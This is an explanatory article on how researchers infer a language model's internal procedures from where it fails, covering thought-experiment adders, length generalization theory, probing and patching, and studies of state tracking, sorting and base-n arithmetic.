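# Inferring how an AI model works from where it fails

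## What can a model's failures tell us about how it works?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic training process changes those numbers until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes down the procedures the finished model uses, so when it adds numbers or follows a rule of grammar, researchers have to infer how from evidence. Some examine the model's internal computations. Others study its behaviour, especially its failures. They look for inputs on which an ability breaks down, then infer what kind of procedure would fail on them.

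Researchers who study a model's failures want to infer its mechanism, the procedure its internal computation follows to turn inputs into outputs. Their evidence is often a failure boundary, the line in some space of test inputs between those the model handles and those it does not. Outsiders have little other evidence about many systems. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, the companies behind many leading models do not release the training data or the trained network. Cognitive scientists have worked under a similar restriction for decades. They commonly follow the neuroscientist David Marr in asking separately what problem a system solves, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. Error patterns are a standard source of evidence about the algorithm.

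### The parts of a language model

Before a model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. It writes a paragraph one token at a time, with each new token added to the input for the next prediction.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens. For each token, this step computes how much weight to give each earlier token and mixes in their information in those proportions. Each layer also has a small network, usually called an MLP, that transforms each token's list separately. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights. The numbers the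 model computes while processing a particular input are called activations.

Training starts from random parameters. A random seed is the value that starts the random-number generator, so two training runs that differ only in their seed normally end with different parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In-distribution inputs resemble the data a model was trained on or first tested on, and out-of-distribution inputs differ from that data in some stated way.

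Many models also write out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, before they answer. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that these steps become part of the token history that every later prediction takes as input, and that the characters on the screen are only a rendering of those tokens. This corrects one point in the common comparison of chain of thought to a scratchpad. When a model adds by writing down each carry, part of its procedure therefore runs through its own text, so its failures are evidence about a different procedure from the one it uses when it gives the sum at once.

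### Why success is weak evidence

Many procedures give the same right answers on ordinary inputs and differ only on unusual ones. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the well-known story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee investigated in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine. But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading small, involuntary changes of expression that told him when to stop. More correct answers under the usual conditions could not have exposed this, because a horse that could count would have given the same ones.

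Mitchell's group found something similar in AI models. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees coloured grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. They asked each model for the rule as well as the answer. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. In the other cases, the stated rule did not fit the examples, or fitted them through a feature the puzzle's designer considered irrelevant, such as the numerical values of the digits that stood for colours. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of the process behind an answer, as Mitchell grants, though in this study the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced. An accuracy score would have counted all these correct grids equally. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive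 science* (2026) gives the same warning about comparing models with people, since two systems can produce similar outputs by different internal computations.

### The inference, step by step

Failures help because rival procedures tend to fail in different places. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. List the mechanisms that could account for the successes so far.
2. Work out which inputs each one would get wrong, and ideally what wrong answer it would give.
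3. Test the model on inputs where these predictions disagree.
4. Compare how probable each mechanism made the result.

Bayes' rule gives the last step an exact form. For two mechanisms A and B and a result r,

$$\frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(r \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The ratio in the middle measures how much the test result favors A over B. If A and B made the result equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the test does not help choose between them, however hard it was. A candidate's signature is a pattern of successes or errors that it predicts and its rivals do not.

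An imaginary adding machine, Adder A, carries correctly everywhere. Another, Adder B, determines whether to carry into a column by checking only the two columns immediately to its right. B's rule is a heuristic because it gives the right answer for many inputs but is not a general method for addition. It fails when a carry arises in one column and must pass through the next two. In 445 + 557, the units make 12, which produces a carry. The tens and hundreds each make 9, so the carry passes through both and becomes the leading 1 of 1,002. To find that leading digit, B checks only the tens and hundreds. Neither produces a carry by itself, so B writes 002.

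Tests with random digits would rarely expose B's flaw on short sums, but often would on long ones. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to ten or more and 10 add up to exactly nine, so the pattern that makes B fail starts at a given column with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. In a three-column sum it can start in only one place, so B scores 99.55%. In a hundred-column sum it can start in 98 places, and 0.9955 to the power of 98 is about 0.64, so B scores about 64%. (Neighbouring places are not quite independent, but an exact count also gives 64%.) On sums built to contain such a carry, B scores 0%.

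Suppose someone tests a machine that is either A or B on random three-column sums. Each right answer is only 1/0.9955, or about 1.0045, times as probable under A as under B, so it takes 665 right answers in a row to shift the odds by a factor of 20. A single sum built so that B gets it wrong is enough to tell which machine it is.

Real models also make random errors, which make the built sum even more useful. Suppose both machines make a random error on 2% of all sums, and assume generously that such an error on a built sum always gives B the right answer. One right answer on a built sum then has probability 0.98 under A and 0.02 under B, a ratio of 49. If the machine is A, reaching the same ratio takes an average of about 9,000 random three-column sums marked right or wrong, because A's random errors now look like B's failures.

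Longer sums are an easier test, and B's score drops sharply on them, but a drop alone doesn't show why a machine fails. A third machine, adder C, carries correctly but makes random errors in 0.45% of columns, so its score also falls as sums get longer.

| | Random, 3 columns | Random, 100 columns | Built, 3 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adder B | 99.55% | 64% | 0% |
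| Adder C | 98.7% | 64% | 98.7% |

A graph of accuracy against length separates A from the other two and hardly separates B from C at all. The built sums do that, and so do the wrong answers themselves. B's errors come from lost carries, so each missing carry leaves the total short by a power of ten, while C's can take any form. (Psychologists have diagnosed children's faulty subtraction rules from their wrong answers in much the same way.)

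The weakest step is the first, listing the rival mechanisms, because the comparison can rank only the mechanisms someone has listed. An Adder D that checks five columns would pass every three-column test that B fails, and anyone who had not thought of D would conclude that the machine was A. Whether behaviour could ever narrow the list to one is a harder question.

### The inference applied to real models

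Language models can behave much like Adder B. They usually write a sum from left to right, so the first digit depends on carries from columns they have not yet written. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that they choose this digit by checking only the next column. With two numbers, this heuristic can't determine the carry only when the digits in that column add up to exactly nine, so it should get the first digit right 97% of the time. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3 and more column totals leave it uncertain, so the expected accuracy drops to 88%. The study compared these figures with the measured accuracy of two open models, Mistral and Gemma, and found that the heuristic accounts for the decline. The prediction is a good one because it derives a specific number from the proposed mechanism and applies to a different task from the two-number sums that first supported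 the idea. The vaguer hypothesis that longer problems are harder also predicts a decline, but gives no reason to expect 88%.

When a model's errors don't follow the expected pattern, researchers have to decide which assumption to give up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a formula for how accuracy should fall as a task gets longer. When models added two numbers of equal length, the formula fitted the results for Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The formula assumes that a model works in the same way at every length, so the researchers suspected that Pro was switching between algorithms. To check, they wrote a prompt that made the models split each number into a list of digits and work through the digits by a fixed procedure. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so that it wouldn't trigger methods the models had already learned. With this prompt, the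 formula fitted the results for all three models.

That result supports the switching hypothesis, which predicted it. It is only weak evidence against other explanations of Pro's erratic errors, because imposing a fixed procedure would remove many sorts of irregularity. A sharper test would look for switching in the original task, for instance by checking whether the type of error changes at particular lengths.

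### A case where someone later opened the machine

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made errors in division. People inferred the mechanism from these failures before they examined the hardware.

Random testing was nearly useless for finding the Pentium's division errors. A message that Coe (1994) quotes in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* describes a trial of about 25 billion random divisions in which only a few came out wrong. Tim Coe, an engineer who had worked on floating-point hardware, used the known errors to build a software model of the divider. In *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!* (1994) he reported that the model reproduced every failing division he knew of. He also found a far larger error than those in the early reports. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying by 3,145,727 should return the first number, but the Pentium returned 4,195,579,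 which is 256 too small. Edelman (1996) describes a tester for such dividers, written by the computer scientist William Kahan, that works on the same principle as the built sums, concentrating on inputs near the critical boundaries inside the division algorithm.

Intel traced the fault to five entries missing from a lookup table. Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff examined the chip's circuitry and counted sixteen missing entries, only five of which trigger the bug (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024). Coe's inference from the chip's behaviour was very good, but it could not have been complete, because a chip missing only those five entries would give the same answer to every division as one missing all sixteen.

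Coe also knew how engineers build dividers, so his list of candidate mechanisms was short and probably included something close to the right one. Language model researchers have no comparable list of the procedures a transformer might learn in training.

### Signatures in animal psychology

Researchers who study animal minds have long argued about the same inference. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, describe a many-to-one problem, in which several cognitive processes can generate any one behaviour. They criticise what they call success-testing, which treats passing a task as evidence that an animal or machine has some impressive capacity. Their alternative, signature-testing, looks for errors, biases and limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*,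 a signature in their sense is any pattern of evidence that narrows the range of possible explanations, whether a little or a lot.

*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Marta Halina, describes an experiment with rooks that shows how this works in practice. Amanda Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a transparent tube containing food, a working trap and a harmless decoy. Seven learned to get the food out, and all seven then solved a second tube with a different decoy. They might have understood how traps work, or they might have learned to avoid the hole with a black disc at the bottom, a rule that works on both tubes. The experimenters therefore built two more tubes in which that rule didn't help and which shared no other useful visual cue. Only one of the seven, Guillem, solved both.

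Guillem may have understood the traps, but Halina argues that a sufficiently powerful form of associative learning could also explain his success. Taylor and colleagues use the term "not-A-then-B error" for the mistake of ruling out one simple explanation and then adopting the favoured one. Adder D presented the same problem. The failures of the other six birds are also informative, but Halina notes that animals may fail such tasks because the apparatus is unlike anything they meet in nature.

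### Double dissociation and Plaut's objection

Neuropsychologists infer how the mind is organised from which abilities brain damage destroys and which it spares. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the two might depend on separate parts of the mind. But the lost ability might just be more demanding, so that damage to a shared system affects it first. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails only the first of two tasks and another patient fails only the second. A difference in difficulty alone cannot easily produce both patterns.

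In *Double Dissociation* (2010), Davies gives an example from memory research. After brain surgery, the patient HM could still repeat a string of digits but could not form new long-term memories. The patient KF had the opposite problem: he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. If that were true, KF should not have been able to learn normally. Davies insists that this argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. The two cases supported theories with a separate route into long-term memory, but a better explanation could still change that conclusion.

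Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a rival explanation by damaging an artificial neural network that had learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. According to Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), removing connections between the letters and the next layer mostly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to a group of units that cleaned up the meanings mostly impaired concrete words. Real patients show both patterns, and a traditional reading would assign the two kinds of word to separate modules. Plaut's network had no such modules. Both kinds of word used the whole network, but concrete words have richer meanings and relied more on the clean-up units. The results also varied from one lesion to the next, and random damage at either site could produce either deficit, which is a serious problem for a method that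 often relies on single patients.

Bullinaria replies that the two damaged sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and that the remaining dispute is over whether to call them modules. He seems to be right about that, but his reply does not justify the simple inference. If one language model fails only at task I and another fails only at task II, we can conclude that the tasks draw on different resources to different degrees. Concluding that each task has its own component requires further evidence.

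### Tools for looking inside

Researchers can damage any part of a model whose parameters they have, as Plaut could with his network. Removing or neutralising part of a model to see what depends on it is called ablation. It is the artificial counterpart of a brain lesion, and its results are difficult to interpret for the same reasons.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some quantity from a model's activations, can reveal a gap between what the model computes and what it outputs. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied models that miscount repeated words. Probes showed that the correct count was present in the activations, and the study traced the failure to a single MLP block that overwrote the count with a fixed wrong answer. Someone who saw only the output would naturally have concluded that the models had failed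 to count. The detailed analysis used one prompt per condition, so it shows that such a gap can occur but not how common it is.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching. They replace some of the activations from one input with those from another and check whether the output changes. If patching in the activations for "7" at one place makes the model answer as though the input had contained a 7, the activations at that place affect the answer.

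Researchers combine such interventions to try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they propose performs a task. But a model may use different circuits for different variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for several variants of the same task, made for example by turning active sentences into passive ones, and tested whether each circuit also worked on the other variants. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in some pairs neither did. No pair of arithmetic variants failed in both directions, so changing a task's surface form does not always make the model use a different mechanism. When it does, researchers may learn nothing about how a model handles active sentences from its failures on passive ones.

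## What does failure on longer inputs show?

Researchers looking for a failure boundary often start with length, because they can make an input longer without changing the task. The same rule works for adding 15-digit and 20-digit numbers, for example, but models still often fail on the longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which models that had learned to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion.

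Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. According to Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, researchers treat it as a test of whether a transformer has learned an algorithm or only a heuristic that depends on length. Wei (2026) argues more strongly, in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, that because addition allows no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule, only a statistical pattern that matches it on the training data.

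### Testing the strong claim

Adder C is a counterexample to Wei's claim about mechanism. It carries correctly but makes occasional random slips, much as people do in long sums, so its errors are no evidence that it lacks the rule. Wei must be right in one sense, since a model that gets long sums wrong does not compute addition at every length, but that only restates the test result.

Wei supports the claim with a network that repeatedly applies one small local rule at every position and rounds the results to discrete symbols. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers without error. The design forces the network to treat column 17 the same way as column 16, so what it learns on short sums also applies to longer ones. An ordinary transformer has no such constraint. When it fails on a long input, the cause could be the rule or whatever supplies the rule's inputs.

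Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found a case where the rule did not cause the failure. They studied looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can carry out more steps on longer inputs. The models started from one entity in an artificial network of facts and followed a list of relations from entity to entity. Each training input consisted of a starting entity and up to 11 relations, for a maximum of 12 tokens.

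One of the two designs they tested keeps the current entity at a fixed position. On each pass it selects the next relation and applies it. On 30-token inputs, the model reached the correct next entity only 5.5% of the time between steps 12 and 19. The researchers then replaced the activations that held the current entity with those from a run on just the first 20 tokens of the same input. Accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. They did not change the relations or the layers that apply them, so the model could still follow relations well past its training length when it had a clean copy of the current entity.

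Wei could reply that keeping the current entity intact is part of the rule. But then "has learned the rule" only means "gives the right answer at every length", and we can infer nothing from a failure about which procedure the model follows.

Success on long inputs can mislead too. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in a list, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Some models gave correct answers on longer lists than they had trained on, although the early intermediate results were barely detectable in their activations. The arithmetic permits shortcuts. For example, if the multipliers include 10 followed by 5, any number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6. A model can ignore everything before that point, so a long list may need no more steps than a short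 one. With prime numbers in place of 50, different numbers don't merge into the same result in this way, and both designs mostly failed on longer lists.

### What theory predicts

Transformers handle inputs longer than those they trained on much better for some tasks than for others. The leading explanation starts from RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to handle longer inputs on a task if it has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language. Copying text is one such task, but only under some conditions. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites the finding that transformers can copy longer strings than they trained on if no token repeats, but fail once tokens do. When every token is different, a model can copy by finding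 the last token it wrote in the original string and writing the one after it. This lookup no longer has a unique answer if that token appears more than once.

Later work made the conjecture precise with a related language, C-RASP, which moves information between positions only by counting. At each position, a program can count how many tokens so far meet some condition and then compare the counts. It can check whether a string contains more a's than b's by comparing two counts at the end. It can also check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep, by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 throughout and finishes at 0. No C-RASP program can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner, which always picks the simplest transformer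 that fits its data, eventually generalises to longer inputs on every task that C-RASP can express.

Real training is far from ideal, so Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of transformers with experiments. They trained small models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome for 13 of 16 tasks, and the next best theory was correct for 10. Two of C-RASP's three misses were bracket tasks with limited nesting, where it predicted that the models would extend to longer inputs, but they did not. The third was a lookup task much like the one for copying. C-RASP has no program for this task because C-RASP cannot direct attention by content, but transformers learned the task and extended it to longer inputs.

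That is a good record, but a correct prediction of failure can still come with the wrong explanation. C-RASP predicts that parity will not extend to longer inputs because no C-RASP program for it exists. In the experiments, transformers could not even fit the parity examples they trained on, which points to a problem with training. For each task, Altabaa and colleagues trained 135 models, combining three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random seeds. They counted a task as extended if any one of the models worked on longer inputs, so any single model might fail on a task counted as extended.

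### Why no training length is safe

The 2025 proof says that the ideal learner succeeds eventually, without saying how long its training inputs must be. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, asked for that length. Suppose that the true rule has a program of size at most c, and that the learner sees the right answer to every input up to some length. For only one rule to fit, that length must reach

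$$f(c)=\max_{P,P'}\ \min\{|w| : P(w)\neq P'(w)\}$$

where P and P′ are programs of size at most c that disagree on at least one input. For each such pair, the formula finds the shortest input w on which they disagree, and then it takes the longest of these over all pairs. With any shorter training length, two different rules could fit the data perfectly.

Chen and colleagues showed that for finite automata, simple machines with n internal states, training on inputs up to length 2n − 2 is enough to guarantee correct behavior on longer ones. For C-RASP, a programming language used to model transformers, Yang and colleagues proved that the required length grows faster than any function a computer could calculate, even for programs with only two layers.

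The proof is by contradiction. If someone could calculate a safe length, they could also decide whether any two given programs ever disagree, by comparing them on every input up to that length. But a C-RASP program can check arithmetic by counting letters. For example, it can test whether the number of x's plus the number of y's in a string equals the number of z's. A more elaborate program can test multiplication by using blocks of equal size. So for any polynomial equation in whole numbers, some program accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution. Deciding whether this program ever disagrees with one that rejects every string would settle whether the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can do that for all equations.

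The result also holds for transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. Real hardware does round. For transformers that round everywhere, Yang and colleagues found that a safe length exists but can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Henry and colleagues, who also study rounding transformers, found that using longer training inputs can be exponentially more efficient than using more of them.

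These are worst cases, and they don't imply that addition is one of them. But they show that a model can fit every training example and fail on longer inputs without any fault in how it learned, because two different rules fit the training data. They also show that correct answers up to some tested length don't, in general, guarantee correct answers beyond it.

### Position, stopping and the random seed

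Attention compares tokens by their content, so most transformers also use a position encoding to represent their order. An absolute encoding gives each position its own code, and a model trained on 32-token inputs has never used the code for position 33. A rotary encoding instead makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. On a task that requires selecting a token by its position, *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) found that models with rotary encodings could apply the learned rule to longer inputs, while those with absolute encodings could apply it only within the training range. Even the rotary models gradually lost accuracy as attention spread over more tokens.

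So two models could both have learned to "attend to the previous token" and still have very different length limits. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calls length generalization a sharp probe of whether a model has learned an algorithm, yet reports that it depends strongly on the position encoding. Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks needed different encodings, so there is no neutral encoding to use for every test. The position encoding is an innocent cause of failure if we want to know whether a model carries when it adds, but it is part of the answer if we want to know how the model finds the next digit.

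Another common cause of failure is stopping too early. Models finish an answer with an end-of-sequence token, and training on short answers can teach them to produce it too soon. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether models could produce the right output when they didn't have to decide where to end it. They used SCAN, a set of artificial commands in which "turn left twice" calls for two left turns. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 40 actions scored 0% on longer ones when they had to end the output themselves. When the researchers blocked the end token and cut the output at the right length, the same models scored 97%.

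Blocking the end token doesn't always undo its effect. Newman and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on sequences of up to 22 actions. Supplying the right length raised their score only from 16% to 18%, but LSTMs trained without end tokens scored 61%. Plots of the ordinary LSTMs' activations showed that once the end token became the most probable output, the activations stayed in place instead of moving on to the next action. This suggests that learning when to stop had altered the network's internal computation, which would explain why blocking the token afterwards barely helped. About 80% of the test items also used a command pattern, such as "walk around left thrice", that never occurred in training, so length wasn't the only difficulty.

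A model's length limit can depend on when its developers stopped training it. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that, with the usual training method, performance on inputs longer than the training length peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, the peak came at 44,000 steps.

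Training on other tasks can also change the length at which a model fails. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and the models failed on longer ones. Transformers with the same architecture could often add longer numbers if they also trained on 32-digit versions of two related tasks, adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. Training on copying the first number did not have this effect. The architecture was therefore capable of adding longer numbers even when the first models failed. But some runs with the additional training still failed, though they differed from the successful ones only in their random starting parameters.

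Two models trained from different random seeds might learn different mechanisms, which makes a seed somewhat different from a position encoding or an end token. If they do, a difference in their length limits would be a clue to which mechanism each one uses. To find out, researchers need models in which they can examine both the length limits and the internal computations.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

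In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to track three or five objects as they changed places. Each training input was a sequence of 100 permutations, or rearrangements, and the model had to give the objects' current order after each one. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

Li and colleagues found that models consistently learned one of two procedures. They found no sign of the more obvious one, updating the order one permutation at a time. A transformer would need a layer for each update, and Pythia-160M has only 12.

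The associative algorithm combines permutations in groups. Grouping doesn't affect the result, so a model can combine the first permutation with the second and the third with the fourth, and then combine the two results. If $h_{t,l}$ stands for what the model holds at token t after layer l, each layer computes

$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{\,l-1},\,l-1}\cdot h_{t,l-1}$$

where the dot means "followed by". After one layer each token holds the combined effect of the last two permutations, after two layers the last four, and so on. Seven layers cover 128 permutations, more than enough for the training sequences.

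The parity-associative algorithm starts with a shortcut, using parity in the early layers to rule out half of the possible orders. A permutation's parity is whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps, which is the same whichever swaps are used. To find the parity of the current order, a model only has to count the odd permutations so far and check whether the count is odd. The algorithm then combines permutations in groups to choose among the remaining orders.

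To distinguish the algorithms, Li and colleagues first used activation patching. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in their first permutation, then copied the activations for the first t tokens, at one layer, from the first run into the second. If the model switched to the first run's answer, the copied activations still held the necessary information about the first permutation. In an associative model, this information moves along the sequence as the groups grow, so a patch in a deeper layer must cover exponentially more tokens. A parity-associative model shows the same pattern, plus a middle region where the patched model recovers information about the order but gets the parity wrong.

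Probes gave a second test of which type a model was. In parity-associative models, a probe could read the parity from an early layer, long before the full order was available. In associative models, it could do so only at the final layer or not at all. The two tests always agreed. Attention patterns also matched this classification, since only parity-associative models had attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations. Two training runs could end up with different algorithms even when they differed only in the order of the training examples.

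Li and colleagues also measured accuracy at different lengths. Accuracy was almost perfect up to some length, usually close to the training length, and then dropped steeply. They recorded the length at which it fell below 98%, both for the exact order and for its parity alone. In associative models the two cutoffs were equal. In parity-associative models the parity cutoff was longer, so over a range of lengths these models got the order wrong but its parity right.

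| | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Deeper layers need exponentially longer patches | The same, plus a region where patches fail to restore parity |
| Probe for the order | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth |
| Probe for parity | Succeeds only at the final layer, or never | Succeeds from an early layer |
| 98% cutoffs | Equal for order and parity | Longer for parity than for order |

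Associative models generally did better on longer sequences. In one experiment, five models were trained on sequences of 25 permutations until they made no errors. At that point, the models developing the associative algorithm could also handle sequences of 50, while those developing the parity-associative algorithm could not.

For the rest of the study, Li and colleagues classified models by their length curves alone, after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing patterns to develop. They were inferring mechanism from failure, as Wei claims one can, and here the inference looks sound. The researchers had two specific candidate mechanisms and had confirmed with other evidence that the curves separated them, and the new models had similar architectures and the same task. A later result gives some independent support, since models that first practised predicting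 parity were classified as parity-associative, as one would expect.

The evidence came from comparing two curves. The curve for the exact order alone would have been much weaker evidence, because an associative model with a low cutoff could produce the same curve as a parity-associative one. The classification could also be wrong about a model that produces the same two curves by a third mechanism. Li and colleagues describe their internal signatures as necessary but not sufficient, so even the patching and probing results do not prove that a model runs exactly the algorithm they wrote down.

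### Two ways to sort

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, typically between 1 and 256, into increasing order. The models had two layers with one attention head each, although one layer is enough to sort. They had no position encodings, which rules out one common explanation for failure on longer inputs. Every model sorted its training lists perfectly.

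The researchers then ablated the second attention step. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the others almost never got a whole list right. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. All the models received the training data in the same order, so the difference came from their random starting parameters. On longer lists, the two-stage models were nearly perfect and the single-stage models failed.

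A small change to the starting parameters could determine whether a model became two-stage. When both layers started at the same scale, 26% of models did. When the second layer's parameters started 30% larger, all of them did, and when the first layer's started 20% larger, none did. On longer inputs, these models mostly behaved like others of their type.

Longer lists are harder because the numbers get closer together. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

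$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and about 2 for a list of 128. For a list of 256, every gap is exactly 1.

A single-stage model writes the next number by spreading its attention over several slightly larger numbers, and later parts of the network pick one. That choice is harder when the numbers are close together. In two-stage models, the first attention step mostly deals with small gaps and the second with larger ones. At intermediate gaps, the first step also seems to set an upper limit for the second, narrowing its search. On lists eight times as long as those in training, the first step in two-stage models gave noticeable weight to about 3 numbers at a time, compared with almost 9 in single-stage models.

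If small gaps cause the failures, single-stage models should also fail on a short list of closely spaced numbers, and they do. Two-stage models could sort a scrambled run of consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116, that was no longer than the lists they trained on, but single-stage models could not. Random testing at that length would almost certainly not have exposed this, because a random choice of 16 numbers from 256 is a consecutive run about once in 4 × 10²² draws. Training used only about 250 million lists. The consecutive runs serve the same purpose as the sums built to expose Adder B. They show that single-stage models failed on longer lists because those lists contained smaller gaps, not because of the length itself.

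The weakness also depended on the training data. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of predictions right on fully consecutive lists, and those trained on lists of 64 got all of them right. Longer lists contain more small gaps, so the models trained on longer lists were trained on more of them. But the largest gap that a model could handle shrank as its training lists got longer.

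Minimum-finding reverses the pattern. Here the model reads a list and writes only its smallest number. Training again produced some models that needed the second attention step and some that didn't, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer lists. Two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models were weaker on lists with repeated numbers. One possible explanation is that n copies of the second-smallest number together compete with the minimum for attention. If the minimum has attention score $a_1$ and each copy has $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies combined only when

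$$a_1-a_2>\log n$$

and a second attention step may help to achieve that margin.

The results were less clear-cut on a third task, making change by always taking the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second step tended to do better on longer inputs, but many models fell between the two types.

### What a length limit can separate

For one-head sorting models, a length test is an excellent way to distinguish single-stage from two-stage models. Single-stage models fail on longer lists and two-stage models almost never do, so one failure is strong evidence that a model is single-stage. In minimum-finding, the same failure is evidence that a model is two-stage. Someone who applied the sorting result to minimum-finding would get the mechanism backwards, even though the tasks are closely related and the models have the same architecture.

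Even for sorting, success on longer inputs no longer identifies a two-stage model once each layer has two attention heads instead of one. In one of Gatmiry and colleagues' two-head experiments, every model was single-stage and every one worked on longer inputs, so a length test would have misclassified them all. In other settings, some two-head models did use the second attention step, and they also worked on longer inputs, so the test could not tell the two types apart. A graph of accuracy against length doesn't show which of these situations applies. The researchers knew because they had ablated the second attention step in each kind of model.

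A length limit therefore identifies a mechanism only if researchers have listed the candidates and worked out or measured where each one fails for that task and kind of model. The failure must also come from the mechanism itself, rather than from an end token, an output limit or small errors that build up over many steps. Without that knowledge, a length limit is more useful as a starting point for further tests. Researchers can ask what else changes as inputs grow, as Gatmiry and colleagues did with gaps, and then vary that feature while keeping the length fixed.

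## What does failure on unfamiliar versions of a task show?

Longer inputs make a model do more of the same work, but researchers can also keep the amount of work about the same and change one of the task's conventions. Addition in base 9, for instance, follows the same procedure as in base 10, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. So 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that has learned to add in a general way should manage both bases, but one that has memorised sums, or a routine that works only in base 10, should fail in base 9.

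A counterfactual task variant changes one convention of a familiar task, so that memorised answers don't help but the same kind of procedure still works. This differs from "what if" reasoning, in which a model has to work out the consequences of an imagined change to the world. Benchmarks such as *The Illusion of What If* (2026) test that kind of reasoning.

### Addition in other bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method. They write a task as $f_w(x)$, where x is the input and w is the set of conventions. Ordinary tests vary only x, but Wu and colleagues varied w in 11 tasks, including running Python programs with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0, fingering guitar chords on retuned strings, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They tested four models, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest.

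These are GPT-4's scores for adding two-digit numbers, in per cent:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Working step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
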